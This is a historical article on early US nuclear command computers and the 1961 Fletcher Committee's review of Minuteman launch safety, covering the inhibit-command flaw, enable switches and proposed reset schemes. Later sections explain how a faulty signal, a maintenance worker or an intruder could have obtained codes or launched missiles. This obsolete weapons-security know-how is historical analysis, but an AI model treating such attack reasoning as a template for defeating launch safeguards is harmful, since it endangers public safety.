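# Security weaknesses and missing stop controls in early nuclear command computers

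## How early computers carried nuclear warnings and launch orders

Nuclear command computers are the machines and coded networks that detect an attack, warn commanders and carry launch orders to the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began to depend on them in the late 1950s, as fast bombers and then missiles left less time to decide. Several of these systems had serious faults. In the 1961 design of Minuteman, an American missile meant to stand ready in unattended silos, an order to stop a launch left the missiles one order away from firing. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), by a group of scientists and engineers chaired by James C. Fletcher, identified that fault about ten months before the first missile was due to be ready.

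A nuclear command system has to do more than send launch orders. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history written for the Defense Department, list its tasks: keep count of one's own forces, receive and pass on warning of an attack, send the launch orders, find out what the strike has achieved, and keep doing all of this during and after a nuclear attack on the United States. The need to keep working under attack causes most of the trouble. An ordinary computer system can shut down when something looks wrong, but a launch network that did so would be useless in a nuclear war, when everything would look wrong.

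### From sensor to weapon

The warning chain began with satellites and radars. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) gives the times involved. A satellite could detect the heat of a missile's engine seconds after launch, and computers turned the raw signal into usable data within minutes. A missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it about halfway through its flight. A missile launched from a submarine off the coast left less time.

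The United States began the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a network of radars, in the late 1950s. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the radars gave fifteen minutes' warning, and warning satellites followed in the early 1970s. By Borning's account, the Greenland radar picked up the rising moon on October 5, 1960, which the designers had not anticipated, and the warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty.

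Warning data went to NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assessed them, whose command post lay under 1,200 feet of granite in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Computers there passed the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles from its headquarters near Omaha. The duty officers at these posts then conferred. A Missile Display Conference was fairly routine. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in the top duty officers, and a Missile Attack Conference brought in the president and other senior leaders. Nobody had called a Missile Attack Conference by the time of Borning's article. The Soviet Union had its own satellites and radars, and reportedly an underground command center about 50 kilometers from Moscow.

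Bomber warnings ran through a separate, older system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). A network of radar stations sent data to large centers, where computers helped operators track and identify aircraft and, if necessary, direct their interception. Each center had two computers, one working and one on standby. Volmar (2019) recounts in *The Computer in the Garbage Can* that the Air Force planned 46 centers, began opening them in 1958, built 22 and ran the last six until 1983. The mass bomber raids SAGE was built for never became the main danger, because the Soviet Union invested in missiles. SAGE mattered more for its influence on the nearly two dozen computerized command systems that the Air Force started in the late 1950s, most of which descended from it in some way.

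SAC's own control network, 465L, dates from the same years. It was meant to give the command faster communications, data processing and displays. Wainstein and colleagues treat its false starts and changes of concept as typical of the period. In 1960 SAC still thought its communications were highly vulnerable to attack.

An order to fire Minuteman missiles would leave SAC headquarters by any or all of four routes: 465L, a dedicated voice line called the Primary Alert System, high-frequency radio, and the commercial telephone. The crew would receive a coded voice message and had to authenticate it by checking for proof that it came from someone entitled to send it. Each crew sat in an underground launch control center responsible for ten missiles, and five centers with their 50 missiles made up a squadron. The U.S. Air Force committee noted that the missiles were required to launch within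 two minutes of the alert signal. It admitted that at first it could not see why, since haste seemed to increase the danger from an "impetuous" officer, but it concluded that the missiles had to launch before they could be destroyed in their silos.

The order traveled by buried cable from the launch control center to the launch sites, each an unattended silo with its missile and electronics. Every site passed the order on to its neighbors, so a valid message entered at one point would spread through the squadron even if an attack had destroyed many of the links. The electronics at each site checked the message. A mechanical decoder then checked an 18-digit code, turning a wheel one step for each correct digit and returning it to the start at any wrong one. The site needed orders from two different launch control centers for an immediate launch. After that, a correct code started a countdown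 that lasted less than a minute.

The Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) was the Pentagon's collection of sensors, command posts, computers and communications. It took shape from the early 1960s and lasted until 1996. *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (Pearson, 2000) describes how the Pentagon, after a long run of failures in the late 1970s, called in some 30 academics, including anthropologists and mathematicians, to help work out how to improve it.

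### Where the machines acted alone

Most of these systems gave people information. BMEWS reported what its radars detected, 465L and WWMCCS moved data and messages between headquarters, and SAGE, which came closest to using weapons, still had operators at its consoles. In the Minuteman squadron network, however, machines carried out the remaining steps once two crews had sent their orders, and no one was at the silo to question the result. The U.S. Air Force committee compared a squadron to "one big digital computer." It also pointed out that the Defense Department's 1960 safety directive dealt mainly with people handling weapons, and so was of little use where "the people have been replaced by a machine."

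This difference affects how much harm a fault can do. When a warning computer is wrong, officers have some minutes to notice. Borning was worried about these systems, but he judged that the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles in the false warnings he examined, because the procedures left room for human judgment and called for confirmation by a second, independent set of sensors. He was less confident about a crisis, when officers would be more inclined to believe a warning.

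That room shrinks under a policy of launch-on-warning, which means firing on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has landed. The National Security Archive says the United States gained a rudimentary ability to do this when BMEWS arrived. The Fletcher committee saw some value in being able to launch the whole force at a signal from a warning system, but elsewhere it wrote that a fast launch should follow from a decision, not necessarily from warning or even an attack.

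### Four kinds of control

People can restrain a system like this in four ways, which are easy to confuse because they can all look like a stop button.

Withholding permission means that the weapon cannot act until someone allows it to. The committee's main recommendation for Minuteman was a control of this type, an enable switch that had to be on for a launch order to have any effect at the launch site. The committee had first considered posting officers in a hardened room beside every silo, each with a switch in the firing circuit. The Air Force's missile development division answered that this would double the cost of operating the missile over five years. The committee settled for putting the switches in the launch control center, one for each of the center's ten missiles. They would be in a locked enclosure that the crew could open only by setting a four-letter code word on four dials.

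Minuteman's inhibit command was a way to suspend a launch that someone else had already ordered. The missile stays where it is unless someone turns the enable switch, but a launch under way goes ahead if no one sends the inhibit command, if it is sent too late, or if the cable fails. A stop command has to arrive before the countdown ends, over a network that may be damaged.

A person overrides a machine's output by deciding that it is wrong and refusing to act on it, though the machine may keep running and reporting. Officers did this during the false warnings of June 1980, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Overriding works only where a person must act before the output has any effect, so it was possible at NORAD but not at a Minuteman silo.

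Each Minuteman silo had a switch that disabled the missile by breaking the circuits to the rocket's igniter and the silo door. Maintenance crews threw it when they entered. The switch was dependable, but someone had to be at the silo to use it, and the missile could not be launched while the circuits were broken.

These controls guard against two dangers, accidental launch and unauthorized launch. In an accidental launch, nobody intends to launch without orders, but a part fails, a stray signal matches a code, or a crew misreads a message. An unauthorized launch is deliberate, carried out by a disloyal crew, for example, or an intruder who has learned the codes. The committee rated the two dangers separately. It found the existing design's risk of accidentally launching a single missile unsatisfactory and its protection against unauthorized launch marginal. The enable switch and some related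 changes raised the accident rating to satisfactory, but raised the rating for unauthorized launch only to slightly better than marginal. The committee thought none of the designs it considered was fully safe from a well-equipped team of spies.

The usual defense against unauthorized use is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to handle a weapon, a code or a launch control alone. SAC applied it to almost every operation. The committee called it a "rule of thumb" and doubted, partly on statistical grounds, that two people were enough where 50 missiles might be launched at once. If one officer in a thousand might turn disloyal, two acting independently would do so together once in a million cases, but people who share the same confined post and the same strain do not act independently. The committee acknowledged that it had no systematic data on this, though it noted that aircraft hijackings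 and attacks on police officers tend to come in clusters. It also asked for a simple wall between the two officers during a launch so that neither could coerce the other, but neither the wall nor the two-person rule protects against a failed component.

### The always/never problem

Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, says the weapons must always work if called upon and must never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent. Feaver and Geers call this the always-never dilemma in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, and observe that many measures that serve one demand put the other at risk. They add that elected civilians should control nuclear weapons more tightly than any others, a requirement that is in tension with both demands.

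Fear of "decapitation" gave the "always" side its force. According to the National Security Archive, top officials worried that a Soviet first strike on the White House and the other command posts would leave nobody to give the order. One answer was to give the order in advance. In May 1957, President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in defined circumstances when there was no time to obtain his decision. From his administration to Gerald Ford's, as many as seven senior commanders held some authority of this kind. This solved the problem of a missing president, but a commander who can act without the president must hold everything that a valid order requires. As Feaver and Geers point out, he can therefore also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him.

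Stop controls have the same difficulty. A command that holds missiles in their silos protects against a mistaken or disloyal launch, but an enemy agent who learns how to send it could use it to keep the missiles from being launched when needed. The Fletcher committee wrote of the "unsafety" of an oversafe system, and remarked that having no missiles at all would guarantee against unwanted launch. It was willing to adopt any safety measure that did not reduce the usefulness of the force, but said only that nobody had yet answered how to balance safety and usefulness where they conflicted.

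### What happens when the cable is cut

Any remote control can lose its connection, so engineers must at least decide whether a weapon that has been cut off will be able to fire. A fail-safe weapon becomes unable to fire when it loses power or contact, while a fail-enabled weapon becomes able to fire.

The enable switch proposed for Minuteman is a simple example of this choice. While the switch was set to "safe," the launch control center would send a steady tone down a buried cable to the launch site, and the missile could not fire as long as the tone arrived. Turning the switch to "arm" would end the tone, and equipment at the site would then close the firing circuits. Cutting the cable would also end the tone and have the same effect. The missile would still need valid launch orders to fire, which could reach it over other lines, but it would have lost the extra barrier provided by the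 switch.

The engineers rejected a fail-safe switch, which would have disabled a missile if its enable cable was cut, because of the risk in war. All the enable cables for ten missiles ran out from one launch control center, so a single explosion there could have cut every cable and disabled ten otherwise intact missiles. In peacetime the fail-safe switch looks plainly better, because a cable cut by a farmer's plow or a saboteur would disable one missile until a crew repaired the line.

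The choice also meant that a crew that lost confidence in its enable equipment and shut it down would have armed all ten missiles, because the tone was what kept them unarmed.

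## The Minuteman stop command of 1961

Minuteman's designers had included the inhibit command before anyone proposed the enable switch. A crew could send the inhibit command if it thought another crew had wrongly ordered a launch. Nobody could call a missile back after launch. According to the National Security Archive, the older liquid-fueled missiles took up to 15 minutes to react, while the solid-fueled Minuteman could launch in seconds. The older missiles' delay was a weakness in war, but it gave commanders some time to change their minds.

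### How a complaint about flexibility became a safety study

The Fletcher committee seems to have grown out of a complaint about strategy. The *Fletcher Committee* file of the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division, which managed Minuteman's development, lists the memoranda that led up to the committee. On November 2, 1960, John Rubel, an official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, sent a memorandum about Minuteman to the Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development. Five weeks later a copy went to General Bernard Schriever, head of the command that developed the Air Force's weapons, with a cover note on Minuteman characteristics "of concern" to the Defense Department. Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in January 1961, and on April 15 he wrote to the secretary of the Air Force about "Minuteman Flexibility." He wrote again on July 14, this time about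 both flexibility and safety.

The Air Force planned a force of 600 missiles with one target each, which gave a commander little flexibility. He could hold back whole squadrons of 50 missiles, but he could not fire part of a squadron or quickly give a missile a new target. The committee thought the best reason for changing this was to keep a nuclear war from growing. The two sides in Korea had tacitly limited the fighting, and opponents might do the same in a nuclear exchange. A commander who could not fire fewer than 50 missiles at a time would have little chance to show such restraint.

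A military argument also favored large groups, since missiles arriving within 30 seconds of one another might overwhelm the missile defenses engineers then expected. The committee treated launching such groups as a special case of selective launch, the ability to fire any missile or group of missiles, and concluded that Minuteman needed the general ability.

On July 26, 1961, the secretary of the Air Force gave the committee four tasks: compare ways of adding flexibility, with the cost and earliest date of each; check Minuteman's safety provisions against the Defense Department's 1960 directive; recommend safety standards for highly automated nuclear weapons; and suggest how an independent group should analyze the launch system. Fletcher, then at the Space General Corporation, had eight colleagues on the main committee, including Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harvey Brooks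 of Harvard, George Rathjens of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency and Herbert Scoville of the CIA. Only one of the eight, Brigadier General Ariel Nielson of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is listed with a military rank. A separate engineering subcommittee under Nicholas Begovich of Hughes compared the technical proposals, and both groups finished in two months.

Contractors were already digging silos for the first Minuteman base, at Malmstrom in Montana. *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (2016) dates the $61.7 million construction contract to February 28, 1961, and the start of excavation for the first launch control center and three silos to March 16. SAC activated the wing that would run the base on July 15, the day after McNamara's second memorandum.

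This overlap was deliberate. Under a policy called concurrency, the Air Force designed, tested and built a weapon and trained its crews all at once to have it sooner. This made any mistake in the design hard to correct. A major change to Minuteman could take two years to get from proposal to a working squadron, and the Air Force wanted its first missile in July 1962. The committee believed that all of its safety features could have been suggested two or three years earlier, when the Air Force held its engineering inspections of the new design. SAC gave its views then, and the committee thought the Defense Department and the president's science advisers would have given very different ones.

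### Five centers, two votes

The launch system treated an order from one launch control center as a vote. When the order reached a silo, the silo's electronics recorded which center had sent it and blocked any further launch order from that center, so that one crew could not vote twice. The electronics also read the war plan in the message, stored the 18-digit code, and reported to the silo's own control center that a launch was in process. A vote from a second center then started the countdown. Because the cable network carried every order to every silo, any two crews could launch the whole squadron, including the 30 missiles that belonged to neither crew.

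The crews could choose between two war plans. In a salvo, all 50 missiles launched together. In a ripple, each missile launched when its silo's timer ran out, and technicians could set the timer for up to half an hour. A ripple could therefore continue for many minutes after the crews turned their keys, and the Pentagon had already suggested adding a way to interrupt one.

If an attack destroyed four of the five centers, a strict two-vote rule would prevent the last crew from launching any missiles. The designers therefore let a single surviving center launch the squadron after a six-hour delay. The silos apparently could not distinguish a sole surviving crew from a traitorous one acting alone, but the delay gave any other surviving crews time to send an inhibit command.

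The Fletcher committee also worried about the months before a squadron was complete. It called the period between the first missile and the fiftieth "extremely dangerous," because several of the squadron's safety rules would not yet be in effect. It did not name the rules, but a voting system offers less protection while some of the voters are missing. The committee asked for a careful activation plan and left the details to others.

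### Launch, inhibit, launch

The inhibit command suspended a vote without erasing it. Suppose the crew at center A misreads a message and orders a launch. The crew at B realizes something is wrong and sends the inhibit command. Later, the crew at C sends its own launch order.

| Order | State of the squadron afterward |
|---|---|
| None yet | An immediate launch needs votes from two centers |
| LAUNCH from A | The silos have stored one vote and need one more |
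| INHIBIT from B | The missiles are on hold, with A's vote still stored |
| LAUNCH from C | The countdown starts in spite of the inhibit command |

C's order might be as mistaken as A's. The system required two votes so that two crews in separate places would each have to conclude that they had a valid order. After an inhibit command, the squadron could launch because of two unconnected errors made hours or perhaps days apart.

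A's order would presumably have launched the squadron after six hours if B's crew had not sent the stop command. But the command could not return the squadron to normal. Technicians had to take action at each of the 50 silos, and until they had finished, some missiles would need only one more vote to launch.

The committee thought this would happen when the crews were least reliable. A launch order followed by an inhibit command would mean a real emergency. The officers at the other centers would be waiting for the order to go and would be, in the committee's words, "quite trigger happy." One might respond to any message that sounded urgent instead of waiting for proper confirmation. A deranged officer could then launch missiles immediately, which the two-vote rule would normally have prevented.

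The engineering subcommittee found that, after a launch order and an inhibit command, crews at some launch control centers might not know that the missiles were in what it called a "cocked" condition. This is plausible given how the silos reported their state. Each silo reported only to its own center, over a single path, so one broken cable could stop a center from receiving reports about a missile. The committee's list of conditions that a silo could report includes a launch in process, several alarms and several tests, but no separate entry for a missile on hold with a vote stored. To learn the state of the whole squadron, its commander had to call the other centers over the buried voice line.

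A straightforward test would not have exposed the fault. If an engineer sent a launch order and then an inhibit command, the missile would stay where it was, as intended. The fault appeared only when another center sent a third order, and a tester would have had to think of trying that. The committee noted that the engineers at the Seattle test site were concentrating on getting the system to work and had no explicit plan yet for testing several aspects of safety.

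### Why two votes beat an inhibit command

The weakness of the inhibit command was partly intentional. The committee's report reproduces an explanation by John Bower of the Rand Corporation, who had studied changes to Minuteman. He wrote that the command existed because the two officers in a launch control center might send a launch order through error, confusion or disloyalty. To keep an enemy agent from using the command to stop the squadron from launching in a war, the designers made a second launch order start the countdown even if the command had been sent.

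The numbers in this rule are sensible. A single center can neither launch the squadron at once nor stop it from launching, and two centers that agree can overcome a third that objects. The designers had found a compromise between the two halves of the always/never problem, and the committee did not ask them to give it up. Like the designers, the committee wanted to keep one officer from permanently inhibiting a launch.

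The rule did not account for the time between votes. When a real order arrived from SAC, all five crews would receive it and send their votes within minutes of each other. Two votes far apart would be much more likely to come from two separate mistakes. The silos treated both cases alike because votes never expired. The solution therefore required a way for old votes to expire, not a stronger inhibit command, which would have given an agent more power.

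### Ways to clear the vote

The committee itself proposed an automatic reset. A short time after an inhibit command, the system would return to its normal state without anyone visiting the silos. In the example above, A's vote would disappear soon after B's command, and an order from C the next day would count only as a first vote. A hostile inhibit command would not hold up a real launch, since a second crew would normally have voted before the delay ran out. Only the delay itself would remain dangerous, because one more order would still fire the squadron at a time when the crews were most on edge.

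In the engineering subcommittee's slightly different version of the reset, the silos would return to normal some time after any launch order from a single center, whether or not another crew had sent an inhibit command. This would also cancel a mistaken order that nobody noticed. But unless the delay were longer than six hours or the engineers made an exception, the reset would conflict with the rule that let a sole surviving center launch after six hours, because the survivor's vote would lapse too. The declassified text does not include the length of the delay or an explanation of how the two rules would fit together.

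Boeing, one of Minuteman's main contractors, and Bower had each proposed a more thorough change, and the committee treated their similar ideas as one. They wanted to abolish the inhibit command and have every launch order expire after a set time, such as five minutes, unless a second center had supported it by then. A single mistaken order would expire on its own, and an enemy agent would have no stop command to misuse. But a crew that saw another's mistake would have no command to stop it, and could only hope that no other center supported the order before it expired. Bower considered another version, with a reset command that erased a specific launch order but worked only after a few minutes, so that an agent could not use it to keep the squadron from launching.

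Orders that expired after five minutes would have left a sole surviving crew unable to launch. To solve this, Bower proposed a roll call in which the surviving crew would send a coded request and every center still operating would reply, either automatically or through its crew. If only one center answered, the silos would from then on accept orders from that center alone, without the six-hour wait. Bower considered this as safe as the existing arrangement and pointed out that it would keep a squadron useful even if an attack split its network into several pieces.

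That advantage is also a risk, because a center that has lost its cables gets no replies, just as it would if the other four had been destroyed. A disloyal crew, or accomplices who had cut the right lines in peacetime, might be able to cause the same silence on purpose, and others would then have no six-hour wait in which to intervene. Bower proposed keeping the roll-call messages secret and never using them before an attack or an imminent launch. This would protect the codes, but it would not help the silos distinguish a destroyed center from a disconnected one.

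A simpler recommendation was to show every crew when the missiles were cocked. The warning would not change the launch logic, but crews could take more care over authentication if they knew that a single order would fire the squadron. A disloyal crew would also learn this from the warning. The subcommittee wanted the warning together with the reset, and the reset would at least keep the warning period short.

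The enable switch dealt with the problem earlier in the sequence. While a missile's switch was on "safe," its silo would pass launch orders to its neighbors but would not register a vote or store the code. In peacetime, a mistaken order from A would therefore leave no vote for C to complete. The reset was still needed in a crisis, when crews might already have turned the switches to "arm," and for any silo that had lost its enable line, since losing the line would also arm the missile.

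The same enable switches could also interrupt a ripple. If a crew turned them back, the equipment would break the firing circuits of the missiles that had not yet launched. The Fletcher committee doubted that this had much value in fighting a war if commanders could already select their missiles. But it could imagine a need to stop a ripple if word came that the crews had used the wrong war plan, or that the first missile or two had launched by accident. The committee considered this a matter of safety and added the feature because the switches made it easy.

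Even so, the stop would have been slow and partial. The designers had put a delay into the return to "safe" so that the electrical effects of a nuclear explosion would not make the mechanism switch rapidly back and forth. Each crew could stop only its own ten missiles, so halting a full ripple would have taken five crews and fifty working lines. If an attack had cut a missile's line, that missile would have stayed armed and launched when its timer ran out.

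### Choosing among the proposals

The committee received these repairs as parts of three larger packages, each of which was also supposed to provide selective launch. The Support Information Network system was named after the cable network that already carried reports from the silos, and would use that network for the enable switches. The Boeing/Bower system addressed missiles by target. The third package, from the Air Force's engineering contractor for missiles, Space Technology Laboratories (STL), would add six digits to the launch order. This would provide 128 war plans, made up of 64 combinations of missiles, each with a choice of two sets of targets.

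| Proposal | Fate of a lone launch order | Earliest use | Ground equipment (STL estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Information Network | Reset after a delay | Main features in the first wing, the rest by the second | $20 million |
| STL's 128 war plans | No improvement in safety | Third wing | $55 million |
| Boeing/Bower | Expired after about five minutes | Fifth wing | $115 million |

The committee could not properly check these figures, and the engineering subcommittee said it did not understand the costs and schedules well enough to comment on them. But the differences were large, and the committee rated the cheapest system the safest. STL estimated that retrofitting it to missiles already in place would cost another $10 million.

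Selective launch was a kind of safety measure. Bower observed that when crews could address missiles one at a time, a mistaken order would affect only the missiles it named. It might just be possible to explain one missile launched in error to the Soviet Union as an accident, but it would be very hard to explain fifty. No system could guarantee that an error would stay limited in this way, and a more complicated order could go wrong in new ways. STL's design included an extra check digit so that a single electrical failure could not turn an order for one missile into an order for several.

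The Boeing/Bower system had the best selective launch and also reported the state of all 50 missiles to every center. However, it required small changes to nearly every part of Minuteman, and the committee judged that it would make an accidental or unauthorized launch only slightly less likely. With the Support Information Network, selective launch required almost nothing extra, since a crew could leave the switches of unwanted missiles on "safe." But it depended on five crews cooperating over the telephone. If an attack destroyed four of the centers, the remaining crew could choose among its own ten missiles, while the other 40 would arm themselves and launch together.

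The Ballistic Systems Division resisted changes of any kind. It worried that "quick and dirty" modifications might introduce new faults into a design that engineers had already begun to test, and it insisted that no change should raise the calculated probability of a false launch. The committee sympathized with the first concern. It replied to the second that calculating a modification's effect on that probability was next to impossible, so engineers would have to use judgment. The committee trusted an independent barrier that people could understand more than a very small calculated probability.

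It recommended installing the Support Information Network system immediately, with the reset and the indication of the cocked condition among its essential features. For the fifth wing, it recommended an entirely new command and control system and a review of the design by another committee before construction.

### What reached the crews

The Air Force acted quickly on at least part of this. The Air Force Ballistic Systems Division file contains a November 6, 1961, letter about the "Fletcher changes," and on November 22 Fletcher wrote to the Air Force to review the equipment changes his committee had recommended. On December 19, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric sent the Air Force a memorandum on Minuteman whose title placed safety before flexibility.

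SAC was concerned about the schedule. It wrote to Schriever on December 9 about the impact of the "Fletcher Committee Program Change" and received a reply on December 26. On January 9, 1962, it sent another message, with the subject "Minuteman Schedule Impact on SAC," to Los Angeles, where the Air Force ran its missile development. SAC had been expecting its first missile in six months, and changes to the launch equipment threatened that date.

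The first missiles arrived somewhat late. Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher who had served on a Minuteman launch crew, places the first deployment during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, three months after the target date. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first squadron became operational on February 28, 1963. The dates alone do not show whether the safety changes caused the delay.

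The launch control centers eventually got some form of enable switch, since a 1973 manual quoted by Blair describes enabling as the step that prepared a missile to recognize a launch command. What happened to the reset is less clear. The best early evidence is a checklist for Minuteman crews, revised on December 30, 1962, which Blair also quotes. It gives instructions for responding to a "programmer launch acceptance alarm," which meant that about half the conditions for a launch had been met and that one more error or malfunction could start a countdown.

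This resembles the state that had alarmed the committee 15 months before, although the checklist covers equipment failures as well as mistaken orders. The crews now had a warning, at least for this condition, but no dependable way to clear it. If the first missiles had an automatic reset, it cannot have covered every case, because the checklist required the crew to calibrate the missile instead.

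Calibration was a maintenance routine that corrected the missile's guidance instruments, and a crew could order it from the launch control center for any of its own ten missiles. In an emergency, the crew could also use it to keep a missile in its silo, because the 1961 design prevented a launch sequence from starting during calibration. According to the checklist, calibration took about two hours and forty minutes.

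The committee's preferred system would have removed this improvised stop. The engineers proposed dropping remote calibration to make room in the missile's memory for more targets, and reusing its command to change targets. They would also have removed the circuit that blocked a launch during calibration, because they saw no more use for it. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone had thought of the circuit as a safety device.

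If the alarm persisted after the calibration ended, the crews had little else to try. Blair writes that SAC would send a security team to park its truck on the silo lid, in neutral. If the lid blew sideways for a launch, the truck was supposed to fall in and crush the missile. By his account, teams did this a number of times during the Cold War, sometimes because instruments in the launch control center wrongly indicated that a launch was in progress.

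## How a Minuteman squadron could have launched by chance or intrusion

A Minuteman crew could try to stop a launch order sent by another crew. The Fletcher committee also worried about launches that no crew had ordered, which equipment failure or a break-in to the system might cause. In its report, now in the files of the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division, the committee singled out the last electrical check before launch, a mechanical decoder in each silo.

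### The last check before launch

A launch order was a message of 56 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The decoder's stepping wheel checked only 18 of them, the fire code. After 18 correct bits in a row, the decoder sent the launch command out on five wires and the countdown began.

The designers had good reason to use a mechanical part here. The earlier checks all relied on electronic logic, so a single kind of fault might get past several of them, but it would be unlikely to also turn a wheel through the right 18 steps. Because of the decoder's position, however, a fault that put a signal directly into it would bypass the votes and the earlier checks, and only 18 bits would have to be right instead of 56.

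Eighteen bits allow 2^18, or 262,144, different codes. A random signal would run through them quickly, because the decoder restarted at the first wrong bit. Half of random tries would fail on the first bit and another quarter on the second, so the average try would last about two bits. The committee put this at roughly a tenth of a second and concluded that a random signal would probably launch the missile in about 15 hours.

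The arithmetic supports the committee's claim. Fifteen hours is 54,000 seconds, enough for 540,000 tries at ten per second. If the tries are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − 1/262,144)^540,000, or about 13 percent, so the chance of a match is about 87 percent. The chance of a match reaches about 50 percent after five hours.

The committee's remedy was to make the decoder unable to accept another signal for at least one minute after a wrong code. The same arithmetic gives the effect:

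| Duration of the random signal | Chance of a match at ten tries a second | Chance at one try a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 50% | 0.1% |
| 15 hours | 87% | 0.3% |
| 30 days | Practically certain | 15% |

The last row matters because the committee thought a hardware failure could go unnoticed for a month. A one-minute delay would have removed most of the danger from a short fault, but a long fault would still have been serious. The committee therefore also wanted the launch control center to monitor the decoder wheel's position constantly, so that a crew would notice if it started to move.

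The 15-hour estimate applies only after a fault has begun feeding a random signal to the decoder, and the committee did not say how often that would happen. The signal also had to supply the large current that the decoder's relays needed. The committee thought a failing power supply might provide it and wrote that such a current "may not be particularly unlikely." A weaker signal might have been enough one stage earlier, in the electronic unit that stored the fire code, where correctly timed pulses were already present.

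The assumption of independent tries is also doubtful. A faulty power supply might produce a steady hum, which would present the decoder with much the same pattern over and over. That pattern would either match the code early or never. The committee suggested that Western Electric, the telephone equipment maker that was studying Minuteman's failures for the Air Force, test the estimate.

The committee was satisfied with the length of the complete launch message. At ten tries a second, random signals would need more than 200 million years on average to match 56 bits. The actual protection was weaker because some of the bits, which identified the sender and the war plan, could vary. A month of random signals at the silo's input was still no great danger, but a month of them at the decoder would almost certainly have launched the missile.

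The Ballistic Systems Division agreed to provide the wheel monitor starting with the second wing, and to add it to the first wing later. The committee wrote that no missile should go on alert without some kind of monitor. Until the permanent one arrived, people would have had to visit the silos to look at the decoders. The committee wanted such visits anyway, since inspecting a firing mechanism by eye was normal practice with other explosive weapons.

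### Stolen codes and open silos

An intelligent intruder who could detect each movement of the decoder's wheel would have needed at most 19 tries to work out the code, instead of hundreds of thousands. The stepping mechanism that rejected wrong codes so quickly would also have revealed how much of his code was right. Each bit had only two possible values, so a wrong guess would have given him the right one, and he could have worked out the code one bit at a time. The committee compared this to opening a safe by listening for the tumblers to fall.

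Electronic equipment can also give off faint signals as it checks a code, and an intruder with good instruments might be able to read them from outside. The committee recommended that Western Electric's engineers try to deduce the code themselves, using a circuit diagram and the best test equipment available. It also wanted the Air Force to set up permanent "devil's advocate" teams to look for weaknesses. The Pentagon later applied this idea to its computers through penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break in.

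It was easier to get the launch codes from the decoders. The committee found that one person could reach the decoders during maintenance and learn the codes from them. With enough time, he could then create two valid launch orders and fire the whole squadron. The voting system offered no protection because the silos identified a launch control center by the coded message it sent, so one person could imitate two centers and cast two votes.

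The committee recommended sending several guards with every maintenance team, so that a theft would take at least three people working together. It also wanted the codes to be "volatilized," so that they would disappear as soon as anyone opened the equipment. Engineers were already making this change when the committee reported. The committee also found that the Air Force handled codes differently at the silos and at the launch control centers, and it asked for the two-person rule to cover the codes from the factory to the silo.

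Intruders could also come from outside. The committee believed that an unauthorized person could get into a silo before guards had time to respond. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021) gives the area of Malmstrom's missile fields as 13,800 square miles, with silos between 3.5 and 17.5 miles from their launch control centers. The committee also expected frequent false alarms from the silos' intrusion detectors and asked for a study of how guards would behave after many of them. It had no specific solution and admitted that nobody else had presented one.

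The cables were even harder to guard. Contractors at Malmstrom laid about 2,100 miles of them. In his study of Minuteman for Rand, John Bower warned that enemy agents could build an underground room beside a cable, measure the traffic and practice sending their own messages. Equipment in the silos could detect some of these attempts, because it recorded when a line carried the opening signal of a message but no valid message followed. However, the record stayed in the silo until the next maintenance visit, and the crew in the launch control center received no warning. Bower wanted the silos to report such signals immediately so that crews could see how widespread the attempt was.

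An intruder might have been able to listen to the squadron's network or jam it from other, less protected lines. The squadron's command cable ran close to the lines of 465L and the Primary Alert System, which brought orders from SAC headquarters, and signals could leak between them. RCA, one of the contractors, said the separation might be as little as 10 decibels, which would let a tenth of a signal's power through. The committee was unsure whether this was a serious problem and asked Western Electric to measure the leakage.

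The Air Force started to worry about intruders before the committee finished. In August 1961, the Ballistic Systems Division, SAC and Air Force headquarters exchanged messages about secret attacks on missile sites. On August 14, a Minuteman program official sent Boeing and other contractors a technical directive on protection against unauthorized launch.

### The failure nobody had imagined

The engineering subcommittee had rated the risk of accidentally launching one missile "unsatisfactory." It considered the risk of accidentally launching a whole squadron lower but still "marginally high." Part of the reason for the difference is that each silo had its own decoder, so a random signal in one decoder would launch only one missile. A squadron launch would require valid messages to travel through the network.

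These ratings looked very different from the calculations of the Air Force's designers, who had to show that the probability of a false launch over ten years was extremely small. Without disputing the arithmetic, the committee argued that the chance that the designers had overlooked the worst way for the system to fail was probably much greater than the calculated chance of a false launch, so "probabilities that small have very little meaning."

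An example with invented numbers shows how an overlooked route to a launch could matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-trillion chance of an accidental launch in ten years, but there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that they have missed a route with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a launch in that time. The combined risk is then about one in 100,000, ten million times the calculated figure. Making the known parts more reliable would hardly change that risk, but finding the missed route would.

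Such a route could have gone unnoticed in many parts of Minuteman. About 1,000 wires left each launch control center, and the same cables carried firing orders, tests, safety commands and maintenance reports. Nobody had operated a weapon this automated, and nobody knew how corrosion, short circuits or a nearby nuclear explosion would affect its cables. During its two months of work on Minuteman, the committee also came across a dangerous defect in the system that alerted SAC's aircraft, which showed how easily people could overlook a serious fault.

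Other weapons engineers were cautious too. In October 1961, the month after the committee finished, the Sandia Corporation wrote in a report on the safety of newly deployed bombs and warheads that equipment malfunctions were "never assumed to be negligible." The National Security Archive has published the report.

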